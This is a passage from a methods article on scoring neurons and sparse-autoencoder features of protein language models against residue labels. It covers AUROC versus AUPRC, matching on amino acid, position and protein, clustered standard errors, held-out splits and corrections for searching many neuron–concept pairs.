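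Their test case resembles the scoring of protein neurons because it uses labels on individual residues. They predicted which residues of an antibody touch its target, as about 27% did. An established model beat a simple baseline that used only how often each position makes contact. It led by 0.02 on AUROC (0.89 against 0.87), 0.07 on partial AUROC up to a false-positive rate of 0.1, and 0.09 on AUPRC (0.74 against 0.65). Randomly adding or removing unlabelled residues left both AUROC measures unchanged on average but shifted AUPRC.

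When they instead added only easy negatives, copies of the lowest-scoring unlabelled residue, AUROC rose towards 1 while AUPRC stayed the same. Protein datasets are full of easy negatives. For a zinc-binding label, most unlabelled residues are amino acids that rarely bind zinc, so a neuron can rank binding residues above them without recognising a binding site. Saito and Rehmsmeier's concern is therefore justified for many protein labels, although the cause is how easy the unlabelled residues are to rank low rather than how many there are.

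McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show mathematically how the two measures treat errors. In the notation used here, with $\mathrm{FPR}(a_p)$ the false-positive rate at the activation of labelled residue $p$, and $D(a_p)$ the fraction of all residues above that activation,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_p\,\mathrm{FPR}(a_p), \qquad \mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\operatorname*{mean}_p \frac{\mathrm{FPR}(a_p)}{D(a_p)}$$

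Dividing by $D$ gives more weight to errors among the highest activations. In the GFP example, suppose K3's activation is slightly higher than T9's instead of equal to it. Two labelled residues then rank directly below unlabelled ones, K3 below F8 and M1 below S2. Swapping either pair raises the AUROC by 0.04. Swapping K3 and F8 also raises average precision by 0.04, but swapping M1 and S2, which rank lower, raises it by only 0.018.

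McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors matter, and that having few positives is not by itself a reason to prefer AUPRC. They recommend AUROC for general comparisons and when missing a positive is a serious error, and AUPRC for tasks such as choosing a few drug candidates for expensive tests. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of them without a citation.

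They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, choosing changes by AUPRC mainly improved the ranking within the first group. Under one procedure, it worsened the ranking within the second. For a binding-site label, the first group could be a well-annotated protein family, and selecting neurons by AUPRC could favour those that work best in that family.

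Papers from 2026 have not settled which measure is best when positives are rare. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, uses average precision as its main measure and also reports AUROC. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a challenge for detecting early cancer, notes that neither measure alone shows how many false alarms a system would produce. In *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026) decline to name a best measure. They find that reducing positives from 50% to 5% lowers AUPRC by at least 0.2 for most combinations of true-positive and true-negative rate.

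Average precision is a fair way to find which neuron's high activations best indicate a given concept, because the concept's prevalence is the same for every neuron. It is less suited to finding which concept best matches a given neuron, because it favours common concepts. For example, the IMGT class of uncharged amino acids covers about three-quarters of residues, so an unrelated neuron gets an average precision of about 0.75 on it.

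Subtracting the prevalence or dividing by it does not solve this. Richardson and colleagues tried both, and the result still changed with prevalence, by an amount that depended on the classifier. It is better to use the precision formula to recompute the curve for every concept at one fixed prevalence, such as 1%. The scores are then comparable, but they no longer measure precision in the real dataset.

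### Balancing the dataset by subsampling

Researchers sometimes keep all the labelled residues and draw an equal number of unlabelled ones at random. For the neuron with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, this has the following effect on a concept with 0.1% prevalence:

| Measure | All residues | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Partial AUROC, up to 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
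| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 1.9% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Average precision | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The first three measures stay the same on average, though the two AUROC measures become noisier. The other measures now describe a dataset in which half of all residues have the concept, and almost no protein label is that common. If the subsampling is random, one can recover the real precision by weighting each false positive by the number of unlabelled residues it represents. A sample of 1,000 unlabelled residues out of 999,000 would contain about 50 false positives, each representing 999 residues, which brings the estimate back to 1.9%.

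The correction works poorly for the best neurons. If none of the 1,000 sampled residues is a false positive, the false-positive rate in the full dataset could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 false positives and a precision of only 24%. Computing the activations takes far more time than sorting them, so there is little reason to discard unlabelled residues once the model has processed the proteins.

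### What to report for a rare concept

Hermary and colleagues found that random predictions can reach an AUROC of about 0.75 by luck in their most imbalanced tests. A deviation that large is typical of a test with a single positive. The number of labelled residues therefore belongs next to every score, along with the following:

- the prevalence among the residues actually scored, and the number of proteins that contain the label
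- AUROC, with the average number of unlabelled residues that outrank a labelled one in a protein of typical length
- average precision, computed without straight-line interpolation
- the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses at one threshold, chosen on other proteins
- partial AUROC and its maximum false-positive rate, if the results will be compared with those from other datasets
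- for a concept with one residue per protein, the share of proteins in which that residue has the highest activation.

For the example neuron at 0.1% prevalence, the main entries would be 1,000 labelled residues in a million, an AUROC of 0.95, an average precision of 0.018, 950 true positives, 49,950 false positives and 50 misses.

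## Controlling for amino acid, position and protein

Unlabelled residues that are easy to rank below labelled ones often differ from them in amino acid, position in the chain or type of protein. A neuron that responds only to one of these differences can get a high AUROC on a concept it does not track.

### Two misleading scores

Cells regulate many proteins by attaching a phosphate group, most often to a serine. Suppose a neuron is on at every serine, phosphorylated or not, and off everywhere else. Serines make up about 6.6% of residues in Swiss-Prot, and few of them carry the label "phosphorylated serine". The neuron is therefore on at all labelled residues and about 6.5% of unlabelled ones. By the formula for on-off neurons, its AUROC is (1 + 1 − 0.065) / 2, or 0.97. Among serines alone, every labelled residue ties with every unlabelled one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

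The second neuron is on at the first 25 positions of every protein. If all proteins have 350 residues and 15% of them begin with a 25-residue signal peptide, the neuron is on at every labelled residue and at 6.1% of unlabelled residues, which are the first 25 positions of the other proteins. Its AUROC on "signal peptide" is again 0.97, but it falls to 0.5 if the comparison covers only the first 25 positions.

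Both neurons carry information about the label, since a phosphorylated serine has to be a serine and a signal peptide has to be near the start of the protein. But that information comes entirely from the amino acid or the position, so naming either neuron after the concept would overstate what it detects.

### Matching on the amino acid

The remedy is to compare only residues that agree on the possible confounder. This gives a matched AUROC, which takes four steps:

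1. Sort the residues into groups that agree on the confounder, such as one group per amino acid.
2. Drop any group that lacks either labelled or unlabelled residues.
3. Compute the neuron's AUROC within each remaining group.
4. Average these scores, weighting each group by its number of labelled residues.

As a formula,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{matched}} = \sum_s \frac{n_{s+}}{n_+}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_s$$

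where $n_{s+}$ is the number of labelled residues in group $s$ and $n_+$ is their total over the groups that remain. The method comes from medical statistics. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, interpret the result as the chance that a random case scores higher than a random control with the same covariate value. *ROCnReg* (2020), which describes a software package for such analyses, gives the same weighting for whole ROC curves.

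Suppose a broader label covers 1,000 phosphorylated residues: 800 serines, 150 threonines and 50 tyrosines. A neuron's AUROC is 0.80 among serines, 0.70 among threonines and 0.50 among tyrosines. Weighted by each amino acid's share of the phosphorylated residues, its matched AUROC is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.77. A study could instead weight by the number of pairs, which gives common amino acids more influence, so it should state which weights it uses.

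The neuron's direction has to be the same in every group. Folding each group's score separately would inflate the result, especially in small groups.

Matching on amino acid suits labels that apply to only some residues of a given amino acid. For "disulfide bond", it compares bonded cysteines with other cysteines. For "aromatic", it leaves no pairs to compare, because each amino acid is either always or never labelled. Adjusting for amino acid is inappropriate for this label because amino acid identity defines the concept.

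### Matching on position

Proteins differ in length, so the researcher has to decide what counts as the same position. Counting from the start of the chain suits signal peptides, while counting from the end suits signals such as KDEL, a sequence of four final residues that keeps a protein in the endoplasmic reticulum.

Grouping nearby positions leaves more pairs but can let the confounder back in. For the neuron that is on at the first 25 positions, the width of the groups changes the score on "signal peptide" considerably:

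| Positions compared | Matched AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same position | 0.50 |
| Groups of 10 positions | 0.55 |
| Groups of 50 positions | 0.77 |

In the last row, the first group contains 25 positions where the neuron is always on and 25 where it is always off. Only the always-on positions contain labelled residues, so position still separates the two classes.

Many units respond to position to some degree. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, tested SAE features from three layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Labels based only on sequence position matched the activity of 62% to 79% of features better than chance, depending on the layer. These associations are statistically significant, but many may be weak, so most features need not be position detectors.

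### Matching on local composition

A residue's neighbourhood can also confound a score. Phosphorylated serines often lie in flexible stretches rich in a few amino acids. Suppose such stretches contain 80% of phosphorylated serines and 30% of other serines. A neuron that is active at exactly the serines in these stretches has an AUROC of 0.89 when phosphorylated serines are compared with all other residues, and 0.75 when they are compared with other serines. The score falls to 0.5 only when serines are compared within similar stretches.

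To match on local composition, one can calculate the shares of a few amino-acid classes, such as charged or hydrophobic, among the ten residues on either side of each residue. Residues with similar shares then form a group. Using the shares of all 20 amino acids would split the data into too many groups.

Units that respond to composition are common enough to justify controlling for it. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses GPT-5's descriptions of 16,384 SAE features from the largest ESM-C model. The descriptions assign 967 of these features (6%) to "compositional bias".

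Regression can control for covariates without dividing residues into groups. Janes and colleagues fit a linear model that predicts a marker from the covariates, using only the controls, and then compare how far each case and control lies from its prediction. For a neuron, the model is fitted on unlabelled residues to predict activation from local composition, and AUROC is computed on the differences between actual and predicted activation. This keeps every labelled residue, but it relies on the model being right. If composition matters only for serines, for example, a model that adds one effect for composition to one for the amino acid will leave some of the confounding.

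Another option is to shuffle the sequence. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA language models, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell bacterial from viral sequences, then shuffled each sequence while keeping its share of the letters G and C. On the shuffled sequences, the classifiers' Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance, was between 0 and 0.13, so the share of G and C explained little of their success. In a protein, one could shuffle the residues around a site and keep the site itself fixed. If a neuron still separates labelled from unlabelled residues just as well, that separation does not depend on the order of the neighbours.

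Matching on composition makes no sense when composition defines the concept. Swiss-Prot has labels for regions rich in particular amino acids, and Hinjos and Urcelay include several in their concept set. For "glycine-rich region", matching on the local share of glycine would remove the concept, but matching on the amino acid is still useful because it shows whether the neuron distinguishes glycines inside such regions from glycines elsewhere.

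### When few matched pairs remain

Each added condition leaves fewer pairs. A protein of 350 residues with one phosphorylated serine has 349 pairs. If it contains 22 other serines, matching on the amino acid leaves 22 pairs. Requiring similar local composition might leave five, and requiring a similar position as well might leave none.

Losing unlabelled residues does little harm to precision if several remain per labelled one. Suppose a neuron is unrelated to the label, and each of 60 labelled residues, all from different proteins, is matched with unlabelled residues in its own protein. The standard error of the matched AUROC is 0.065 with one unlabelled residue per labelled one, 0.044 with five and 0.039 with 22. An unlimited supply would lower it only to 0.037.

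Losing labelled residues is worse, because the standard error rises to 0.088 if only 15 of the 60 can be matched, with five unlabelled residues each. About one in eight unrelated neurons would then have an AUROC above 0.6 by chance.

The residues left after matching may also be unrepresentative. Strict matching tends to remove sites in unusual surroundings, which may be the ones that matter most for the concept. A neuron could score 0.9 on the matched sites and fail on all the others. A paper should therefore report the number of labelled residues before and after matching alongside the score. If matching removes most of them, it is better to match on one confounder at a time, or to use wider groups and accept some remaining confounding.

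Residues from the same protein are not independent, so resampling single residues will usually give a confidence interval that is too narrow. For clustered data, Janes and colleagues advise resampling whole clusters. For neuron scores, the clusters are proteins, or protein families if the dataset contains many related proteins.

### Pairs within one protein and pairs across proteins

Pooling all residues, as Pomerants and colleagues do, mixes two kinds of comparison. Some pairs come from the same protein, while others compare a labelled residue in one protein with an unlabelled residue in another. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, show that the pooled score splits exactly into these parts:

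$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \sum_i \sum_j \frac{n_{i+}\,n_{j-}}{n_+\,n_-}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{ij}$$

Here $\mathrm{AUROC}_{ij}$ compares the labelled residues of protein $i$ with the unlabelled residues of protein $j$, and the fraction is that comparison's share of all pairs. Terms with $i = j$ compare residues within one protein. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of bias in medical prediction, gives the same split for two groups of patients.

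Sudjianto and Liu illustrate the formula with six items in two groups, which could just as well be residues in two proteins:

| Protein | Activations of labelled residues | Activations of unlabelled residues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 |

The labelled residue has the higher activation in eight of the nine pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.89. All five cross-protein pairs are in the right order, as are three of the four within-protein pairs, so the within-protein AUROC is 0.75. The error is in protein B, where the neuron does no better than chance.

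In this example, 44% of the pairs are within a protein. In a real dataset, the share is tiny. Suppose 20,000 proteins have 350 residues each, and 1,000 of the proteins contain two labelled residues each. Then 696,000 of about 14 billion pairs, or 0.005%, are within a protein. A neuron could order all of them wrongly without noticeably changing the pooled score.

Properties of whole proteins can therefore produce a high pooled AUROC. Suppose the 1,000 labelled proteins form one enzyme family, and a neuron is on at every residue of that family and no others. Its pooled AUROC on the label "active site" is 0.98, but its within-protein AUROC is 0.5 because it carries no information about where in the protein the active site is. The same can happen with any property that differs between proteins with and without the label, such as overall amino acid composition or source organism.

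Pooling can also lower the AUROC of a good detector. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on labelled and 2 on unlabelled residues in half of the proteins, and 1 and 0 in the other half. Its AUROC is 1 within every protein. But labelled residues in the second half have lower activations than unlabelled residues in the first, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75 if the two halves have the same number of labelled residues and the same number of unlabelled ones. Janes and colleagues found both kinds of error in data simulated for two medical centres. The pooled ROC curve was too high when the share of cases differed between the centres and too low when it was equal.

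A pooled ROC curve uses one threshold for all proteins. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) explains that such a curve is not an average of the curves for the separate groups. The within-protein AUROC is such an average, with each protein as its own group. Both are worth reporting, because a neuron that scores well only within proteins has no single activation level that marks the concept across all proteins.

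### Using only proteins that contain the label

Hinjos and Urcelay take the simpler precaution of drawing unlabelled residues only from proteins that also contain labelled ones. This works for the enzyme-family neuron, which is on at every residue in those proteins, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. It does not work for every neuron that recognises a type of protein, because in nearly all pairs the labelled and unlabelled residues still come from different proteins.

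For example, transporters often cross the cell membrane many times, while many receptors cross it once. Suppose that, of the proteins containing the label "membrane-spanning", half are transporters with 40% of their residues labelled and half are receptors with 5%. A neuron that is on at every transporter residue and off at every receptor residue covers 89% of the labelled residues and 39% of the unlabelled ones. Its AUROC within this set of proteins is 0.75, even though its activation is the same inside and outside the membrane-spanning parts of a transporter.

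The precaution also does nothing about amino acid or position, and it can make a position confound worse:

| Neuron is on at | Label | All residues | Only proteins with the label | Within each protein | Matched on the confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every serine | Phosphorylated serine | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 (amino acid) |
| The first 25 positions | Signal peptide | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 (position) |
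| Every residue of one enzyme family | Active site | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 (protein) |
| Every residue of transporters | Membrane-spanning | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 (protein) |

In the second row, removing proteins without signal peptides removes all the neuron's false positives and the only evidence that it responds to position. Matching on both protein and exact position is impossible, because no two residues in one protein share a position. For signal peptides, the useful comparison is with the same positions in other proteins.

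Drawing equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled residues from each protein would fix the transporter case, since the neuron would then cover 89% of both groups. It would not fix the opposite error, in which differences in a neuron's general level hide a good detector. *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls* argues, for medical imaging, that researchers who match controls to cases must still adjust the ROC curve for the matched characteristics. For a neuron, this means computing the score within each protein.

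### Activations next to a site

Because activations also depend on the residues on either side, a neuron may be active beside a site as well as on it.

Suppose a protein of 350 residues has one labelled site, and a neuron is on at the site and at the two residues on either side. Only four of the 349 unlabelled residues are false positives, so the AUROC is 0.994, but precision is 20%. If the comparison covers only the five residues on either side of the site, the AUROC falls to 0.80. The score thus depends on the proportion of close neighbours in the comparison.

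A neuron can also mark a site by activating on the residue next to it. If it activates only on the residue immediately after each site, its AUROC on the label is slightly below 0.5, even though every site can be located exactly from its activations. Plotting the average activation at each distance from the site, for example from ten residues before to ten after, shows both patterns.

If activity beside a site should not count as an error, one can leave a margin of a few residues out of both groups, as Pomerants and colleagues do around repeats. A margin also helps with domains, whose annotated boundaries are often approximate. But the score then doesn't measure whether the neuron's activity marks the exact edge. Reporting the score with and without the margin shows how much the margin changes it.

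Masking helps separate the effect of a residue's own letter from the effect of its context. The researcher masks a residue, runs the model again and records the neuron's activation at the mask token. If labelled positions still have higher activations than unlabelled ones, the neuron's activation must depend on the surrounding sequence. Masking one residue at a time takes 350 runs for a 350-residue protein, and masking several at once is faster but removes more context.

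Masked positions should be compared only with other masked positions, because a neuron may respond to the mask token. They should still be matched on amino acid, because a neuron that responds to serine may also be active at a masked serine that is easy to predict from context.

### Splitting proteins by similarity

Scoring a neuron on held-out proteins guards against a lucky choice of neuron, direction or threshold only if those proteins are different enough from the ones used to make the choice. Splitting residues at random puts neighbouring residues from the same protein in both sets. Splitting whole proteins at random avoids this, but can still put nearly identical relatives in both sets.

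Results for whole models show how much it can matter whether a test protein has relatives in the training data. *RumiFold* reports weighted F1 scores for several models that predict protein functions. On all test proteins, RumiFold scores 0.683 and GO-GPT v2 scores 0.666. On test proteins that share less than 50% of their sequence with any training protein, RumiFold falls to 0.508 and GO-GPT v2 to 0.511, so RumiFold loses its lead. These proteins may also be harder for other reasons, so the lack of relatives may not explain the whole drop.

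The usual solution is to cluster proteins by sequence similarity and keep each cluster on one side of the split. Lindsey and colleagues do this for their DNA sequences. Setlur and colleagues cluster Swiss-Prot at 30% sequence identity and take at most one protein from each cluster, which also prevents large families from dominating the data. But distant relatives can share a fold and an active site even when their sequence identity is below 30%. A claim that a neuron detects a function across families needs a stricter test, in which the final score comes from families that were not used to choose the neuron.

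Large families can dominate the score even when the split is clean. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labelled residues belong to one family, and ten other families have ten each. A neuron that is on at all of the large family's labelled residues and nowhere else has an AUROC of 0.95. Computing the AUROC separately for each family and averaging gives (1 + 10 × 0.5) / 11, or 0.55.

### When the data change the reading

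The best-known warning about relying on a single dataset comes from research on language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual dimensions of the 768-dimensional vector that summarises a sentence in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. They called these dimensions neurons. For each one, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most.

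Among Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events on particular dates. On novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Across four datasets, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit.

They also tested whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily as a unit's activation increased. This was true of 23% to 30% of unit–word pairs within a single dataset, but only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some units were consistently related to particular words.

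The researchers attribute the changing patterns partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of the model's activation space. Protein families may also occupy different regions. But looking at the top ten sentences is a much weaker method than computing AUROC over a whole dataset, so the study gives no estimate of how often an AUROC label would change.

More recently, Lindsey and colleagues tested an SAE feature from Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA. Evo 2's developers had linked the feature to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. The test used 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes, the feature was clearly active in the prophages and quiet elsewhere. In others, it was active at a low level throughout or in places unrelated to prophages.

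The feature still reached an average MCC of 0.636 after the researchers smoothed the signal and filtered out weak or short candidates, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations. They also rescaled scores within each genome, which helps when overall activity varies between genomes. The classifiers they tested had two to ten times as many false positives per negative sequence on whole genomes as in controlled tests. Whole genomes contain more regions that resemble prophages, such as other mobile DNA.

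Setlur and colleagues trained classifiers on Swiss-Prot that use the local shape of the protein chain and some information about its amino acids to predict where each SAE feature of a protein model is active. They then tested these classifiers on 50,000 families of proteins found by sequencing DNA from the environment. Depending on the layer, only 169 to 420 of the 10,240 features had a median AUPRC above 0.5.

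The other features did not necessarily change meaning. For most features, the classifiers already performed poorly on held-out Swiss-Prot proteins, with an AUPRC below 0.3. The predicted structures of the environmental proteins were also less reliable. Some descriptions did carry over well. For example, AUPRC for one feature linked to twisted beta sheets was 0.62 on Swiss-Prot and averaged 0.73 on six new families.

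The same check is easier for a neuron scored against a residue label, because it requires no classifier. The researcher computes the matched AUROC separately in each held-out family and reports both the mean and the spread. A neuron that scores 0.90 in each of ten families has the same mean as one that scores 1.0 in eight and 0.5 in two, but only the first neuron's label holds in all ten.

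## Baselines and the search over many neurons and concepts

Scoring studies usually test many neurons against many concepts. Pomerants and colleagues computed more than 560,000 scores for ESM-3 alone and kept the highest one for each neuron. The highest of many scores is usually above 0.5 even if no neuron is related to any concept, so a high score is hard to interpret without knowing how high the top score would be by chance.

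### The highest of many chance scores

Suppose a neuron is unrelated to a label, its activations at different residues are independent, and ties are rare. Its AUROC then averages 0.5, with a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}} \approx \frac{0.29}{\sqrt{n_+}}$$

The approximation holds when unlabelled residues far outnumber labelled ones, as they do for most protein labels. The standard error is then about 0.009 with 1,000 labelled residues and 0.065 with 20, regardless of the exact number of unlabelled residues.

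Chance scores roughly follow a normal distribution, and the highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.65 standard errors above the mean. The best of 150 concepts therefore scores about 0.52 if each has 1,000 labelled residues, and 0.67 if each has 20. Folding gives every concept a second chance to score high, which raises these to 0.53 and 0.69. Searching over neurons raises the maximum further:

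| Search, without folding | 1,000 labelled residues | 20 labelled residues |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, one concept | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One neuron, best of 150 concepts | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| One concept, best of 100,000 neurons | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Best of all 15 million pairs | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Real maxima are somewhat lower than these, because many neurons resemble each other and many concepts overlap. When a set includes both rare and common concepts, an unrelated neuron's best match will usually be one of the rarest, since their scores vary most.

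An ordinary p-value does not account for choosing the best match among many concepts. Bykov and colleagues test the winning label for each image neuron with a Mann–Whitney test at the 0.05 level. With 50 images per class out of 50,000, an AUROC of 0.58 passes that test, but the best of 1,000 classes would average about 0.63 for an unrelated neuron. Their example labels score between 0.82 and 0.96, so the search is unlikely to explain them, but the winning label for almost any neuron with no real match would also pass the test.

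Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, corrected for the search. They compared 2,304 units of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, with medical diagnosis codes, and multiplied each p-value by twice the number of unit–concept pairs. The best pair was significant in only two of four prediction tasks. In one of the other two, the chosen unit had the strongest association with "transport accidents" of any unit, yet its corrected p-value was 1.00. Some unit always ranks first, so a top rank alone is not evidence that the unit represents the concept. They acknowledge that their test assumes independence between units and between concepts, which the model's layers and the hierarchy of diagnosis codes both violate.

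### Residues from the same protein

The standard error above also assumes that residues are independent. Residues in the same protein share a family, an overall composition and much of their context, so a neuron with a high activation on one labelled residue often has a high activation on the others. Fifty labelled residues from one domain may therefore provide little more information than one.

If each protein with the label has $m$ labelled residues, and the activation ranks of two such residues have correlation $\rho$, the $n_+$ labelled residues are worth only about

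$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n_+}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose 1,000 labelled residues come from 20 proteins, with 50 in each, and the unlabelled residues come from thousands of others. A neuron scores 0.56:

| Correlation | Effective number | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.00000000005 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.065 | 0.35 |

Even a weak correlation turns overwhelming evidence into moderate evidence. A Mann–Whitney test on pooled residues always reports the first row.

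DeLong's method is the most common way to estimate the standard error when the AUROC is not 0.5. For each labelled residue $p$, let $V_p$ be the fraction of unlabelled residues with lower activations. For each unlabelled residue $q$, let $W_q$ be the fraction of labelled residues with higher activations. Ties count as half, and both quantities average to the AUROC. If $S_V$ and $S_W$ are their sample variances,

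$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{S_V}{n_+} + \frac{S_W}{n_-}$$

In the ten-residue GFP example, the labelled residues have $V$ values of 1, 1, 1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the unlabelled ones have $W$ values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1 and 1. The variances are 0.072 and 0.032, so the AUROC of 0.82 has a standard error of 0.14. But all ten residues come from one protein, so the standard error doesn't measure how the score would change in another.

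Obuchowski extended the method to clustered data. Her version adds up the deviations within each cluster before squaring them. With proteins as clusters and $A$ for the AUROC, the total for protein $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{p \in i}(V_p - A) + \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{q \in i}(W_q - A)$$

and the squared standard error is approximately the sum of $D_i^2$ over all proteins. If 50 labelled residues in one protein all have high activations, their deviations accumulate instead of partly cancelling. When every protein contributes a single residue, the result is nearly the same as DeLong's.

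Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* documents an implementation that takes only a score, a label and a cluster identifier for each observation. In its example of 65 arteries in 36 patients, one reader has an AUROC of 0.984 with a standard error of 0.011. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.963 to 1.005, even though AUROC cannot exceed 1. Symmetric intervals often extend above 1 when the AUROC is close to 1, and neuron studies tend to highlight AUROCs in that range.

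Resampling whole proteins, or whole families if many proteins are related, avoids the impossible values and requires no variance formula:

1. Draw proteins at random with replacement until the sample has as many proteins as the dataset.
2. Keep every residue of each drawn protein, and count a protein twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Compute the neuron's AUROC on this sample.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

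Neither method can do much for a label that occurs in only five proteins, and a paper should then list the five scores.

In *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, Bay, Glynn and colleagues (2023) simulated data on eyes within people within families, which are nested like residues within proteins within protein families. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true AUROC 93.8% of the time with DeLong's method, 93.5% with Obuchowski's, and 95.1% with their own three-level method. Resampling, which they tried in one setting with 20 families, achieved 93.5%.

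These differences are surprisingly small, probably because the simulation labelled each eye at random, so a family with high scores raised the scores of labelled and unlabelled eyes alike. Protein annotations are clustered within proteins. A domain label may cover a hundred residues in one protein and none in the next, so ignoring which protein each residue comes from can cause a much larger error, as in the table above.

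Another approach is to draw one observation per cluster, compute the AUROC, and average over many draws, as *Within-Cluster Resampling Methods for Clustered Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Data* proposes for eye ratings. This works poorly for rare residue labels because each draw contains few positives. With 1,000 proteins that each have 350 residues and one labelled site, drawing one residue per protein gives only about three labelled residues.

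### Choosing on some proteins and scoring on others

A correct standard error does not correct for the bias from searching many neurons and reporting the best. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, explain that DeLong's method assumes a fixed scorer and test data that played no part in producing it. In simulations that met these conditions, the method had a false positive rate of about 5%, as intended. Picking a neuron for its high AUROC on the same residues used to test it violates these conditions, and the resulting confidence interval is centred on an inflated value.

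Picking the best of many neurons inflates its AUROC, and scoring it on proteins that weren't used to pick it removes the inflation. For a concept with 20 labelled residues, the best of 100,000 neurons unrelated to the concept has an average AUROC of 0.77 on the proteins used to pick it and 0.50 on new ones. Simon and Zou split their 50,000 proteins in half, found the best feature for each concept on one half, and reported its F1 on the other. When counting features that match a concept, they required an F1 above 0.5 on both halves.

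Hinjos and Urcelay add a cross-validation step between choosing units and testing them. They use half of the proteins to shortlist the units that best separate labelled from unlabelled residues. They then divide this half into five parts and repeatedly fit the shortlisted units on four parts and check them on the fifth. Finally, they test the unit with the best average score on the other half of the proteins. They also fix their list of concepts before computing any scores.

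For a study of neurons, the full procedure is:

1. Fix the concepts, the rules for excluding residues and the AUROC convention.
2. Divide the proteins into a selection set and a test set, keeping similar sequences together.
3. On the selection set, choose the best concept for each neuron, along with the neuron's direction and any threshold.
4. On the test set, compute the AUROC of each chosen pair once, with a standard error based on whole proteins.
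5. Correct the test-set p-values for the number of chosen pairs.

The correction in step 5 covers only the tests made on the test set. With 3,500 neurons and 150 concepts, that is 3,500 tests instead of 525,000. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05 / 3,500, or 0.000014. This requires an AUROC of about 0.54 when the effective number of labelled residues is 1,000, and about 0.76 when it is 20.

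Bonferroni's correction keeps the chance of any false match below 5%. Researchers who report thousands of neurons may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among those they report. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $M$ p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/M$, and accepts the first $k$ pairs.

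Step 3 is also worth repeating on the test set to see how many neurons keep the same best concept. A neuron can score 0.95 on both sets even though its best concept changes from "isoleucine" to "isoleucine or valine", in which case neither name is reliable.

### Random tokens and amino acid identity

These steps address chance correlations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes these from a harder problem, effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network would give. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions of a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper reproduces the effect with 300 film-review sentences and a language model with random weights. Several directions in the model's activations correlate, at the uncorrected 0.05 level, with whether a review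 is positive. A correction for multiple tests is enough to remove results like these, but it does not remove the larger effects.

The random-token baseline of Pomerants and colleagues replaces each concept's tokens with random ones and controls only for chance. If the proteins average 350 residues, the roughly 3,000 repeats give even the tryptophan concept more than 10,000 labeled residues, and the rarest concepts about 3,000. The baseline AUROC should then be only about 0.51 or 0.52, and any neuron whose activation depends on the amino acid will exceed it.

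A neuron can even reach a perfect score without encoding any biochemistry. Suppose it gives each amino acid $b$ its own fixed value $v_b$, and let $t$ be the amino acid with the highest value. For the label "$t$", every labelled residue has activation $v_t$, which is higher than the activation of any unlabelled residue, so the AUROC is 1.0.

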